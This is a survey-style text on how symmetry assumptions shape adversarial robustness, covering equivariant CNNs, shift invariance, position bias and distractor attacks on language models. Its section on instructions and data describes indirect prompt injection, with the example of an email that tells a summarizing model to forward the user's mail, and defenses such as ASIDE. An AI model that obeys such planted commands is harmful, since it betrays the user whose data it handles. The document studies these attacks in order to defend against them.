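An ordinary convolution is equivariant to shifts but not to rotations. Applying a filter to a rotated image gives the same result as applying the filter, rotated the opposite way, to the original image and then rotating the output. Unless the network happens to have learned that rotated filter too, its responses to the two images will differ.

Group convolution solves this by applying each filter in every orientation as well as at every position:

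[x ⋆ ψ](g) = Σᵤ x(u) · ψ(g⁻¹u)

Here x(u) is the brightness of pixel u, ψ is the filter, and g combines a shift and a quarter turn. After g moves the filter, the inverse g⁻¹ maps pixel u back to the filter weight that lands on it.

Suppose a patch of 2 by 2 pixels has 1s in its left column and 0s in its right, and a filter has +1 on the left and −1 on the right. The filter's response is 2. Turning the filter clockwise by a quarter turn at a time gives 0, −2 and 0, so the responses in the four orientations are (2, 0, −2, 0). If the patch is turned clockwise by a quarter turn, they become (0, 2, 0, −2). The same numbers have shifted by one place, so a layer that applies the filter in all four orientations is equivariant to quarter turns. The maximum over orientations is 2 in both cases, so it is invariant to them.

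*Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* (2023) describes the three stages of a full network. The first layer adds an orientation axis to the data, as in the example. Later layers use filters that also span this axis, so they can detect combinations such as a horizontal edge above a vertical one, in any overall orientation. A final pooling step removes the axis. The survey also cites a theorem that a linear map is equivariant if and only if it is a group convolution.

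In Cohen and Welling's networks, all orientations of a filter share one set of weights. The networks reached error rates of 2.28% on randomly rotated handwritten digits and 6.46% on CIFAR-10 without added training images, both lower than any earlier method's.

### What the guarantee covers

An invariant classifier gives every transformed copy of an input the same label, whether that label is right or wrong. Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) point out in *Can we have it all?* that it also has the same weaknesses on every copy. Shifts, flips and 90-degree rotations only move pixel values around, so they don't change the size of a perturbation. If δ fools an invariant classifier on an image, then δ rotated by 90 degrees fools it on the image rotated by 90 degrees. The two images therefore have the same robustness margin, but the symmetry doesn't determine how large that margin is.

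Designers can also encourage invariance by training on transformed copies of the data, but *Training or Architecture?* (2021) stresses that this never proves a model invariant, as an architecture can. For images, the architecture's guarantee is exact only if the transformation maps the pixel grid onto itself. Rotating a photograph by 10 degrees requires interpolating between pixels, which introduces small artifacts. Objects represented as points in three-dimensional space don't have this problem.

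Building a symmetry into a classifier also assumes that the transformation doesn't change the label. Rotation symmetry suits microscope images of tissue, which have no natural top, and *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018) applies group convolution to them. But a classifier for handwritten digits shouldn't be invariant to half turns, because a 6 turned upside down is a 9.

### Attacks that rotate and shift the image

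An attacker can rotate or shift an image instead of changing its pixels individually. Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018) tested whether rotation-equivariant networks resist such attacks better in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*. They rotated images by up to 10 degrees, shifted them by up to 3 pixels, and also used an attack that bends an image locally. The table gives the average attack success rate on images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

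| Data and network | Rotation | Shift | Both | Local bending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: ordinary | 1.2 | 2.6 | 6.2 | 92.6 |
| Digits: group convolution | 0.9 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 80.1 |
| Digits: Harmonic Network | 4.8 | 17.6 | 20.5 | 77.7 |
| CIFAR-10: ordinary | 77.9 | 88.8 | 88.4 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-10: group convolution | 52.1 | 66.5 | 70.1 | 83.1 |
| ImageNet: ordinary | 6.5 | 3.4 | 6.8 | not tested |
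| ImageNet: Oriented Response Network | 5.4 | 4.3 | 5.7 | not tested |

Dumont and colleagues found that group convolution helped against rotations and shifts on both datasets they tried, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) still cites the finding. But the mathematical guarantee of equivariance cannot explain the gain, because these networks are equivariant to quarter turns and mirror reflections, and the attacks never rotated images by more than 10 degrees. Harmonic Networks are equivariant to rotations by any angle, yet they did worse than ordinary networks on digits. The benefit may come from better features in general, since the group-convolutional network also made fewer errors on unaltered CIFAR-10 images (6.1%, compared with 8.9%).

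Dumont and colleagues also tried two attacks on individual pixels, FGSM and DeepFool, which searches for a small change that crosses the decision boundary. Both fooled nearly all the networks completely, with or without rotation equivariance.

### Two dots on a gray background

*Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple case in which a symmetry makes pixel attacks easier. The training set has two images, each with d pixels. One has a white dot on a gray background, and the other has a black dot in the same place. If gray is 0, white is 1 and black is −1, the images are a distance of 2 apart. A linear classifier with its boundary halfway between them gives each image a robustness margin of 1.

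Now suppose that the classifier must also give the right answer wherever the dot appears, with shifts wrapping around at the edges. Let w be its list of weights, scaled so that ‖w‖₂ = 1. A white dot at pixel i gets a score of wᵢ, and a black dot there gets −wᵢ. Averaged over all positions, the scores are

white: (w₁ + … + w_d)/d    black: −(w₁ + … + w_d)/d

The gap between the lowest white score and the highest black score cannot exceed the gap between these averages. For a weight vector of length 1, the sum w₁ + … + w_d is at most √d, which it reaches when all the weights equal 1/√d. The widest possible gap is therefore 2/√d. With equal weights, the classifier uses only the average brightness of the image. Singla and colleagues proved that, for any training images, a shift-invariant linear classifier with the widest margin separates the classes by average brightness alone.

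For a 28-by-28-pixel image, the gap shrinks from 2 to 2/28, or about 0.07, and each image's robustness margin is half the gap. An attacker can fool the classifier by darkening every pixel of the white-dot image by slightly more than 1/784, which is about a sixth of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file and leaves the white dot plainly visible.

Shift invariance alone does not require such a small margin. A white dot and a black dot in different places are √2 apart, so no shift-invariant classifier can give both a margin above √2/2, or about 0.71. A simple nonlinear rule reaches this limit for images of any size. It adds the values of the brightest and darkest pixels and classifies the image as white if the sum is positive. The smallest successful attack on a white dot dims it to 0.5 and darkens one other pixel to −0.5.

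Training does not find that rule. Singla and colleagues proved that, in the limit of infinite width, a two-layer convolutional network that averages its responses over all positions learns the brightness boundary, even though its architecture is not linear. Finite-width networks behaved the same way. Fooling a fully connected network took a change of length close to 1, while a shift-invariant one took only about 1/√d. The fragility comes from the symmetry together with the implicit bias of training.

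### Shift invariance in trained networks

Singla and colleagues then tested real datasets of handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing. Fully connected networks and fully shift-invariant convolutional networks had similar clean accuracy, but the fully connected ones were more robust to PGD attacks, especially when the attack budget was large.

Those networks differ in more than their symmetry, so the researchers also varied shift invariance within one design. They used a single convolutional layer with filters as large as the digit images and changed only the padding, the border of wrapped-around pixels that lets a filter slide. Without padding, the filter fits in only one position, so the network is fully connected. Networks with more padding were more shift-invariant and less robust. The share of images for which the network kept its answer after a random shift was 18% without padding,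 38% with 20 pixels of padding, 71% with 24 and 98% with 28.

Larger networks are only approximately shift-invariant, because many of their layers skip pixels and pad images with zeros. On photographs of house numbers, residual networks had much higher clean accuracy than fully connected networks but lower accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10, AlexNet and a sparse fully connected network gave the same answer after a shift for 35% and 29% of images, respectively, compared with over 75% for residual networks. These two networks had lower clean accuracy than the residual networks but lost it more slowly as the attack budget grew. AlexNet was also the least shift-invariant and most robust of the convolutional networks tested on ImageNet.

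These comparisons only show a correlation, since AlexNet differs from newer networks in many ways. Singla and colleagues also found vision transformers less shift-invariant and more robust than convolutional networks, but transformers showed no inherent robustness advantage in later comparisons that matched model size and training.

An experiment on artificial data suggests when shift invariance makes a network easier to fool. Singla and colleagues built two datasets with inputs of 2,000 numbers and measured the average ℓ2 change needed to fool each network. In the first dataset, the examples were random vectors at right angles to one another. With 200 examples per class, the average change was 0.060 for a fully connected network and 0.024 for a shift-invariant one. In the second dataset, one class contained waves with odd frequencies and the other contained waves with even frequencies. The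 result reversed, with 0.103 for the fully connected network and 0.326 for the shift-invariant one. Shifting a wave produces another wave of the same frequency, so the shifted copies of the two classes remain well separated. The shifted copies of a random vector spread in all directions, which leaves less room between the classes.

### Changes that a network ignores

A network can also fail by being too insensitive to changes in its input. In an invariance-based adversarial example, the attacker changes the input so that its correct label changes but the network's answer stays the same. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term and showed how much an input can change without changing the network's answer.

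One image classifier is fully invertible, so its outputs contain enough information to reconstruct the input exactly. For an image made up of d numbers, the network also has d outputs, but only the first 1,000, one for each ImageNet category, determine its answer. The attack combines these 1,000 outputs from one image with the remaining outputs from another, then runs the network backward. The result looks like the second image, but the network gives it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 categories as it gives the first image.

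The classifier was reasonably accurate, with an error rate of 29.5%, compared with 28.7% for the standard network VGG-19. Jacobsen and colleagues found the same weakness in ResNet-152, an ordinary non-invertible network, by using gradients to search for images with nearly identical outputs.

Jacobsen and colleagues trace this invariance, which the designers did not build in, to the usual training loss. That loss rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label, but not for using all the relevant evidence. The 1,000 outputs used for classification can therefore ignore any further sign of the category. They propose an extra training term that penalizes the network if a second classifier can predict the label from the unused outputs.

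### When protection against small changes goes too far

Training a network to ignore small perturbations can make it ignore meaningful changes. In the two-dot example, moving a white dot by one pixel changes the image by √2 in the ℓ2 norm, and so does replacing it with a black dot one pixel away. Requiring the classifier to give the same answer for every change of up to √2, in order to cover small shifts, therefore also requires it to call some black dots white. A shift-invariant architecture can instead ignore the shift without ignoring the change in color.

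If a classifier gives the same answer everywhere within ε of an input, and some image in that region belongs to another class, the classifier must be wrong about that image. This invariance conflicts with accuracy only when ε is large enough that, for some inputs, the correct label changes within that distance.

Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that a classifier of handwritten digits can keep its answer when the correct answer has changed. They attacked a classifier with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test images, no ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 0.4 could change its correct answer. The attacks altered digits within this limit until people read them as different digits. The classifier agreed with the human labels on 63% of the images altered by a program and 12% of those altered by hand.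 These errors did not violate the guarantee, which only ruled out changes in the classifier's answer.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) likewise reports that classifiers trained to withstand norm-bounded attacks are more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than undefended classifiers are.

### Rotation against pixel robustness

Kamath and colleagues proved that ignoring rotations can conflict with ignoring small pixel changes, although a network could in principle do both, since rotation does not change what most photographs show. In their artificial task, one number in each input matches the label, +1 or −1, with probability p. Each of the d other numbers is mostly noise, with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 2/√d or −2/√d. The label determines which averages are positive and which are negative, and a rotation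 moves this pattern around in a circle.

By changing each weak number by at most 4/√d, or 0.04 when d = 10,000, an attacker can make the weak numbers of an unrotated input from one class look just like those of a rotated input from the other. A classifier that handles the rotated input correctly can then avoid an error only by relying on the first number. If p is 0.8, a classifier with 95% accuracy on rotated inputs can have at most about 76% accuracy under attack.

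The experiments covered digits, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet. Both ordinary and group-convolutional networks became more invariant to rotation and less robust to PGD as they were trained on larger random rotations. Adversarial training with larger budgets raised pixel robustness and lowered invariance to rotation. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for VGG-16, an ordinary convolutional network.

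| Training | Unaltered images | Random rotations of up to 180° | PGD, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 34.0% | 0.05% |
| Ordinary, on rotated images | 85.0% | 83.8% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 80.1% | 33.1% | 44.9% |
| Adversarial, on rotated images | 54.6% | 53.7% | 32.8% |
| Adversarial, then ordinary on rotated images | 85.5% | 84.0% | 0% |
| Rotated images, then gradually harder combined training | 66.6% | 63.0% | 37.2% |

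In the fifth row, the network lost all the pixel robustness it had gained in the first stage. The last row shows the remedy Kamath and colleagues propose, which applies both kinds of change together and increases the rotations from 120 to 180 degrees and the budget from 2/255 to 8/255 during training. This method beats plain adversarial training on rotated images in every column but falls well short of the best figure in each.

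Most of these results concern training on rotated images, which is different from adding group convolution to a network that trains on upright ones.

### Reported gains from equivariant layers

In *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) studied that second case and reached a more favorable conclusion. They trained small convolutional networks with rotation-equivariant layers, scale-equivariant layers or both, without adversarial examples. A scale-equivariant layer applies the same filters to several resized copies of the image. In the most successful mixed design, ordinary and equivariant layers process the image side by side and the network joins their outputs. Under PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 on CIFAR-100, the ordinary network had 2.5% accuracy, compared with 24.7% for a network with a rotation branch, 21.3% with a scale branch and 29.6% with both.

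Their best CIFAR-10 results come from a 10-layer network in which every convolutional layer is rotation-equivariant. It kept 64.96% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.01, but the usual perturbation limit for this dataset is three times as large, at 8/255 (about 0.031). At 0.03 the network kept 52.37%, close to the 54.0% of an adversarially trained ordinary network in the same comparison. At 0.05 the equivariant network kept 37.8% and the adversarially trained one 42.1%. At 0.10 the equivariant network fell to 12.46%.

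Wang and colleagues' theory explains little of this. They prove that an equivariant network's output is equally steep at all rotated copies of an image, but this doesn't limit how steep it is. They also argue that equivariance smooths the network's behavior along the set of transformed copies, but they acknowledge in their proof that it doesn't constrain changes in other directions. With quarter turns, an image has only four such copies, and they are normally far apart, so any small pixel perturbation leads away from the set.

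Results on corrupted photographs are much weaker. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog and blur, at four perturbation budgets. The averages for the mixed designs and the ordinary network were as follows.

| Network | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.28% | 1.34% | 0.38% | 0.15% |
| Rotation branch | 13.59% | 3.28% | 0.81% | 0.23% |
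| Rotation and scale branches | 2.95% | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Rotation and scale branches, weighted sum | 3.01% | 0.07% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Equivariant layers in sequence | 2.76% | 0.10% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The rotation branch nearly doubled accuracy at the smallest budget. Adding a scale branch, which had helped on uncorrupted images, lowered accuracy below the ordinary network's. At a budget of 0.03, close to the usual one, every network's accuracy was below 1%. The table doesn't include the fully equivariant network.

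### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they tested different kinds of attack. Dumont and colleagues found gains in robustness to rotations and shifts, while Singla and colleagues found losses in robustness to pixel changes, and the same network can show both. The studies also made different comparisons. Singla and colleagues mostly compared convolutional networks with fully connected ones, Kamath and colleagues varied the rotations in the training images, and Wang and colleagues changed the layers.

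Dumont and colleagues reported that FGSM fooled rotation-equivariant networks almost completely, but Wang and colleagues reported 73% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.01 for a CIFAR-10 network with the same kind of layer. Differences in budget, depth and training may account for part of the gap. Attack strength also matters, because weak attacks can make a network look robust, and Wang and colleagues used only FGSM and PGD. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes the popularity of AutoAttack partly to its automatic checks that the attacks have converged. Until someone tests the fully equivariant networks with such checks, 52% at ε = 0.03 is best read as an upper limit on their robust accuracy.

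The studies may also differ in which features the symmetry leaves available. Average brightness is fragile in the two-dot example, whereas the frequency of a wave is robust. Krumtünger, Sevior and Usman (2026), in *Feature-level analysis and adversarial transfer in rotationally equivariant quantum machine learning*, examined this directly in a rotation-equivariant classifier designed for a quantum computer. The classifier samples an image along concentric rings. It can use the average brightness of each ring and how patterns on different rings line up, but not absolute angles. The researchers disrupted these features one at a time to see which the trained classifier relied on.

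They attacked the quantum classifier with perturbations made for ordinary neural networks. It was most vulnerable where it relied on the ring averages, though the extent varied with the dataset. When they removed the ring averages from its output stage but kept its rotation symmetry, it became substantially more robust to these transferred attacks. They did not test attacks designed for the quantum classifier.

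## What language models assume about order, relevance and familiar problems

Attention, which vision transformers use to combine image patches, has its own symmetry. If the output for each word in a sentence can depend on every other word and nothing marks their positions, reordering the words only reorders the outputs. Such a network couldn't distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". A language model, which writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next, has to break this symmetry, and the usual ways of doing so favor some parts of a text over others.

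Three parts of a transformer language model's construction affect how it reads.

- The tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model receives a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding, and never the letters themselves. If someone replaces a letter with an identical-looking one from another alphabet, a reader sees no change but the model receives different tokens.
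- The causal mask lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Engineers can then train the model to predict every token in a document from the ones before it.
- The position encoding marks where tokens stand, often through the distance between them.

Other biases come from pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. Most textbook problems state only the facts needed to solve them, and a famous puzzle nearly always appears with the same answer. A model that learns these regularities predicts ordinary text well, but it may still apply them to an input written to violate them.

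### Early and late positions

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains the effect of the causal mask by analyzing networks that consist only of attention layers. In each layer, a token's new representation is a weighted average of its own representation and those of earlier tokens. Suppose a text has three tokens, and each gives equal weight to itself and every earlier token. After one layer, the last token's representation depends equally on all three tokens. After two layers, it depends about 61% on the first token, 28% on the second and 11% on the third.

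| Layers | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | 79% | 18% | 4% |

The first token gains influence because it contributes both directly and through every later token that has already taken in information from it. Wu and colleagues proved that, if the network's weights stay bounded, the first token's share of the influence approaches 100% as the number of layers grows, whatever the tokens mean.

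An attacker could exploit this bias toward earlier tokens by changing only their order. Suppose one of three tokens counts as +1 toward an answer and the other two as −1 each. After one layer, their weighted average is −0.33 in any order. After three layers, it is 0.57 if the positive token comes first and −0.93 if it comes last.

Position encodings pull toward recent tokens instead. One kind, the decay mask, lowers the attention score between two tokens by m for each place that separates them. In a single layer, the influence of a token x places back therefore falls roughly as e^(−mx). Over several layers it is roughly proportional to

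C(t + x, x) · e^(−mx)

where t is the number of layers after the first, and the binomial coefficient C(t + x, x) counts the routes by which information can travel x places. This influence peaks at a distance of about t/(eᵐ − 1). For m = 0.1, the peak is 95 tokens back when t = 10 and 285 tokens back when t = 30, so a deeper network draws more on the distant beginning. Rotary encoding, a common alternative that rotates each token's vectors by an angle proportional to its position, leads to the same trade-off with a gentler decay.

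Wu and colleagues checked the theory on small networks. Each input listed eight labeled items, and the network had to give the label of the item that matched a query. The training data favored no position. In the tests, they swapped the positions of the correct item and a competing one and compared accuracy. Deeper networks favored early positions more strongly, whichever position encoding they used, and the decay mask shifted the preference toward recent items more than rotary encoding did.

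Studies of earlier language models found that they retrieved facts best from the beginning and end of a long text, an effect called "lost in the middle". Shuffling the worked examples in a prompt could also lower accuracy considerably. Wu and colleagues found that their small networks reproduced the U-shaped pattern only when the training data favored the first and last positions, which suggests that the effect comes partly from data. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, attribute more of it to the architecture. In their analysis, the causal mask, position encoding and skip connections, which transformers share with residual networks, together produce broad, often U-shaped patterns of influence when the number of layers is limited. Once skip connections are included, the first token does not have to dominate even in a very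 deep network. Both theories describe influence inside idealized networks, so neither predicts how many answers would change if someone reordered the inputs to a current commercial model.

### Irrelevant sentences

Standard attention cannot ignore a token completely. The softmax function, which turns attention scores into weights, gives every token the model can attend to a weight above zero. If one relevant token scores 5 points higher than each irrelevant token, its weight is e⁵, or about 148, times as large as each of theirs. It receives 88% of the total weight among 20 irrelevant tokens, but only 13% among 1,000. The model has to learn to disregard irrelevant tokens, which training can achieve by widening the gap between scores.

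By 2023, researchers had shown that irrelevant sentences substantially hurt language models' performance on grade-school math problems, according to *Implicit Reasoning Steering via Concept Chaining* (2026). In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (2025), Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues looked for sentences that would cause errors when added to any math problem. Their main target was DeepSeek R1, which was trained to reason step by step before it answers. Because R1 is slow and expensive to run, they searched for attacks on a weaker model, DeepSeek V3. A second model rewrote each problem up to 20 times, and a third checked V3's answers.

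The search led V3 to a wrong answer on 574 of the 1,618 problems it had originally solved. R1 also appeared to get 114 of these rewritten problems wrong. When people checked the 114, only 60% still had their original meaning, and R1 was actually wrong on about 80% of those, which leaves roughly 55 errors.

One successful addition was advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings. Rajeev and colleagues added it to a problem about a woman who spends $25,000 to open a store, has expenses of $1,500 a month and recovers her costs in ten months. V3's answer for her monthly revenue changed from the correct $4,000 to $4,625. She would need $4,625 if she first had to set aside a fifth of her profit ($2,500/0.8 + $1,500), so V3 apparently treated the advice as a condition of the problem.

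The researchers then added three general-purpose sentences, one at a time, to 225 new problems. R1's error rate was 1.5% without them, and it made an error with at least one of the three on 4.5% of the problems. For a smaller model trained on R1's outputs, this combined rate was 8.0%, or 2.83 times its normal error rate. The combined rates overstate the effect because the attacker gets three chances at each problem. Even if the added sentences did nothing, three independent attempts with an error rate of 1.5% would produce at least one error 4.4% of the time, though this figure would be lower if the model tended to fail on the same problems each time.

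The results for single sentences are more informative. A question suggesting a wrong number doubled R1's error rate, and the savings advice multiplied it by 1.7. The remark that cats sleep for most of their lives had no effect on R1 and multiplied the smaller model's error rate by 1.24. The paper's abstract, however, says that the remark more than doubles the chance of an error. The sentences also made answers longer. In 16.2% of cases, R1's response was more than twice its original length, which uses more compute even when the answer is right.

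Irrelevant material does more damage when it resembles the evidence a model needs. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added distractors to 11 existing tests of reasoning, document search, tool use and alignment. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model of 2025, averaged 77.8 without distractors. It averaged 70.8 with a random document, 62.5 with an unrelated chat history and 48.0 with text written to look relevant to the question.

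The last of these is a relative drop of 38%, but the averages are harmonic means, which a single low score pulls down sharply. With ordinary means, that drop would be 29%, and the largest drop in the study, 81% for a small DeepSeek model, would be 45%. The effect also depended on the task. Look-alike distractors lowered Gemini's score on competition math only from 87.7 to 83.2, but its score on questions that require combining several documents fell from 84.0 to 33.0.

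More reasoning has not reliably stopped distractors from misleading models. In *DAGGER* (2026), reasoning models did better than standard ones on math problems with distractors, but they still lost 14 to 20 points and used about five times as many tokens. The most harmful distractors gave quantities for something related to the question's subject. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy fell as models spent more tokens reasoning about noisy inputs, and that attention concentrated on the distractors, especially when the answer was wrong.

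Lee and colleagues reduced the bias by changing the training reward. With look-alike distractors, a 4-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 24.6 to 31.5 when they rewarded it for correct answers, and to 33.4 when they also rewarded it for identifying the useful information. Training it to imitate good answers lowered the score to 16.7.

### Familiar puzzles with a changed condition

In a well-known puzzle, a farmer must take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that has room for only one of them at a time, and the answer is seven crossings. A version in which the boat has room for all three uses most of the same words, but the answer is one crossing. Suppose 99 out of 100 texts that begin this way end with the standard answer. A model that relied only on the resemblance would be right 99% of the time, and pretraining would do little to train it to check the size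 of the boat.

Changing that one condition changes the correct answer but not the model's answer, which makes the altered problem a text counterpart of the invariance-based adversarial examples that Jacobsen and colleagues found in images.

Researchers test whether models rely on memorized solutions by altering problems the models have probably seen. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes two such tests. MATH-Perturb changes math problems so that the original method no longer works. RoR-Bench makes smaller changes, and changing only the numbers clearly lowered accuracy, which suggests that the models had memorized some solutions.

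*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence. It tests 18 models, including the strongest public ones of late 2026, on 544 questions that people find easy. In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model had solved the familiar version of a puzzle instead of the one given, or had accepted a false premise. Fewer than one in ten responses were wrong, so these errors occurred in less than 1% of all responses. The estimate is rough because another language model sorted the errors by type.

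People make such errors too. Three of the four people who tried one candidate question, about an event that never happened, named a real treaty.

### Repeated attempts and close variants

Kelly and colleagues designed their test to measure consistency. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three variants that rename things, reorder clauses or change the layout of a picture while keeping the same kind of task. The researchers collected six answers to each question and calculated the chance that four picked at random would all be right. If five of the six are right, that chance is one in three. A model's score for a family is the chance that 16 answers picked this way, four for each question, are all right.

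| Model | One answer right | All 16 right | All 16 right, math and symbols | All 16 right, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |

These five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when all 16 answers had to be right. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 93.4% on a single try and 73.7% on the stricter measure, where refusals accounted for 2.5 points of the shortfall.

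Some decline is unavoidable, because 16 answers give more chances for error than one. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were independent, it would get all 16 right only 70% of the time. Its actual score is much higher because most of its errors come from a few questions that it gets wrong almost every time.

Those questions rarely make up whole families. In most of the families where one of the 12 best models made any error, it erred on only one of the four questions. The models could evidently do the task but failed on a particular version of it, and different models often failed on the same version. In one family about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models got the same version wrong. Of the 108 answers to that version, 78 were wrong, compared with 11 wrong answers across the other three questions combined. Shared biases are a plausible reason for this overlap, as they are for the transfer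 of adversarial images between networks.

The researchers kept only questions and variants on which at least one of a panel of earlier models had failed, so the 86% average is not an estimate of reliability in everyday use. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on a single try, but unlike the models, they did not attempt the variants or repeat any questions.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The nine best models did well on text, getting all 16 answers right for 83% to 97% of the text-only families. Extra reasoning helped mainly with symbols and text. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score from 55.1% to 97.5% on math and symbols, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision.

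Models can also be sensitive to changes that are irrelevant to the task. In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) studied typos, invisible characters, look-alike letters and different prompt layouts in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They selected tasks on which such changes lowered performance by more than 1%, so their experiments do not show how common the problem is.

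Zhou and colleagues argue that the effects of small random changes need not cancel out. If a ReLU neuron's input is 0, raising it by 1 gives an output of 1, while lowering it by 1 leaves the output at 0, so the average output shifts from 0 to 0.5. They correct for such shifts by subtracting a constant from the model's output scores. This can help when the shift has moved answers across a decision threshold, but not when it has only brought them closer to the threshold from both sides.

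### Instructions and data in the same text

Suppose an email program uses a language model to summarize a message that contains a command to forward the user's other mail. The program's request is an instruction and the message is data, but the model receives both as one sequence of tokens and may follow the command. Planting such a command is called indirect prompt injection. Language models are convenient partly because they don't require instructions and data to be separated, so a user can put a request, examples and background material in one ordinary text.

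Developers usually mark the boundary with special tokens or a warning in the prompt, but the model still has to learn to act on these marks. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that such measures are useful but do not create a hard security boundary.

In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) argue that perfect protection is impossible in a standard transformer. Such protection would require that decisions, such as whether to refuse a request or use a tool, depend only on what untrusted text means, not on how someone has encoded it.

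First, a word has the same embedding in an instruction as in a document, so the model must infer from context where the word came from. If instructions and data are equally common, the lowest possible error rate for telling them apart is

½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if their internal representations have identical distributions and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. A distance of 0.98 would mean an error rate of at least 1%. Second, attention mixes information from untrusted tokens into the same representations that determine the model's decisions. Third, no finite training set can check that the model behaves the same way for every possible encoding of the same content.

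The embeddings certainly overlap, but decisions depend on representations in later layers, and in the first step Pant and colleagues only assume that those overlap too. The result sets no minimum on how often an attack must succeed, so successful attacks could still be very rare. It does not cover systems that process instructions and data in separate networks, block attention from untrusted text to the parts that make decisions, or let an outside program decide which actions are permitted.

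*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) builds the distinction between instructions and data into the embeddings. It leaves instruction tokens unchanged and rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees, turning each pair of numbers (a, b) into (−b, a). The same word therefore has a different representation in each role. The surrounding software assigns the roles, so text inside a document cannot change its own role from data to instruction.

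Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters using the rotation, and compared them with standard versions that used special tokens and a prompt to distinguish instructions from data. The training examples were ordinary instruction-following tasks without any attacks. To measure separation, they placed an unrelated request in either the instruction or the data, and gave a high score to models that carried it out only when it was in the instruction. The rotation raised this score by 12 to 44 percentage points with little loss of usefulness. It also lowered the average success rate of indirect attacks on four benchmarks.

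| Benchmark | Standard model | With rotation |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, in-distribution | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, out-of-distribution | 45% | 36% |

On the last benchmark, however, attacks on Llama 2 7B succeeded slightly more often with the rotation than without it. An earlier design, which adds a learned offset to data embeddings instead of rotating them, gave almost no average improvement on these benchmarks.

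A further experiment showed that the rotation itself contributes to the protection. When the researchers gave an injected request the embeddings of an instruction and changed nothing else, the model carried out the request almost twice as often.

In one of the rotated models, a simple linear classifier could tell instruction tokens from data tokens with 100% accuracy from the first layer, but the rotated models still followed some injected requests. A model can therefore represent the distinction without always acting on it. The attacks came from fixed benchmarks and involved a single exchange, so an attacker who adapted to the design might succeed more often.

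An outside program that controls permissions does not depend on the model making the distinction. In the email example, it could block any forwarding the user hasn't approved, even if the model followed the injected sentence. But it would not by itself prevent the sentence from distorting the summary.

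## Stereo depth estimation and the game of Go

Training spreads a network's assumptions over millions of weights, so it is often hard to tell which one an adversarial input exploits. Stereo cameras and Go programs are easier to study. In stereo vision, engineers designed the method that makes the main assumption, and a short calculation shows how a pattern can break it. In Go, researchers suspected that convolution caused a surprising weakness, and they tested this by building a program without convolution.

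### Depth from two cameras

A stereo camera consists of two cameras side by side. An object appears at slightly different places in the two images, and the difference, called the disparity, is larger for nearby objects. Suppose a point is a distance Z in front of the left camera and X to its right. A camera with a focal length of f pixels shows the point fX/Z pixels to the right of the image's center. The right camera sits a distance B further over, called the baseline, so it shows the same point at f(X − B)/Z. The disparity d is the difference:

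d = fX/Z − f(X − B)/Z = fB/Z, and therefore Z = fB/d

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 0.2 m apart, fB is 200. An object at 20 m has a disparity of 10 pixels, and an object at 10 m has a disparity of 20.

The formula is exact, but the computer first has to find d. For each pixel x in the left image, it looks along the same row of the right image for the best match. *DepthVanish* (2025) writes the rule as

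d*(x) = the d that minimizes C(x, d)

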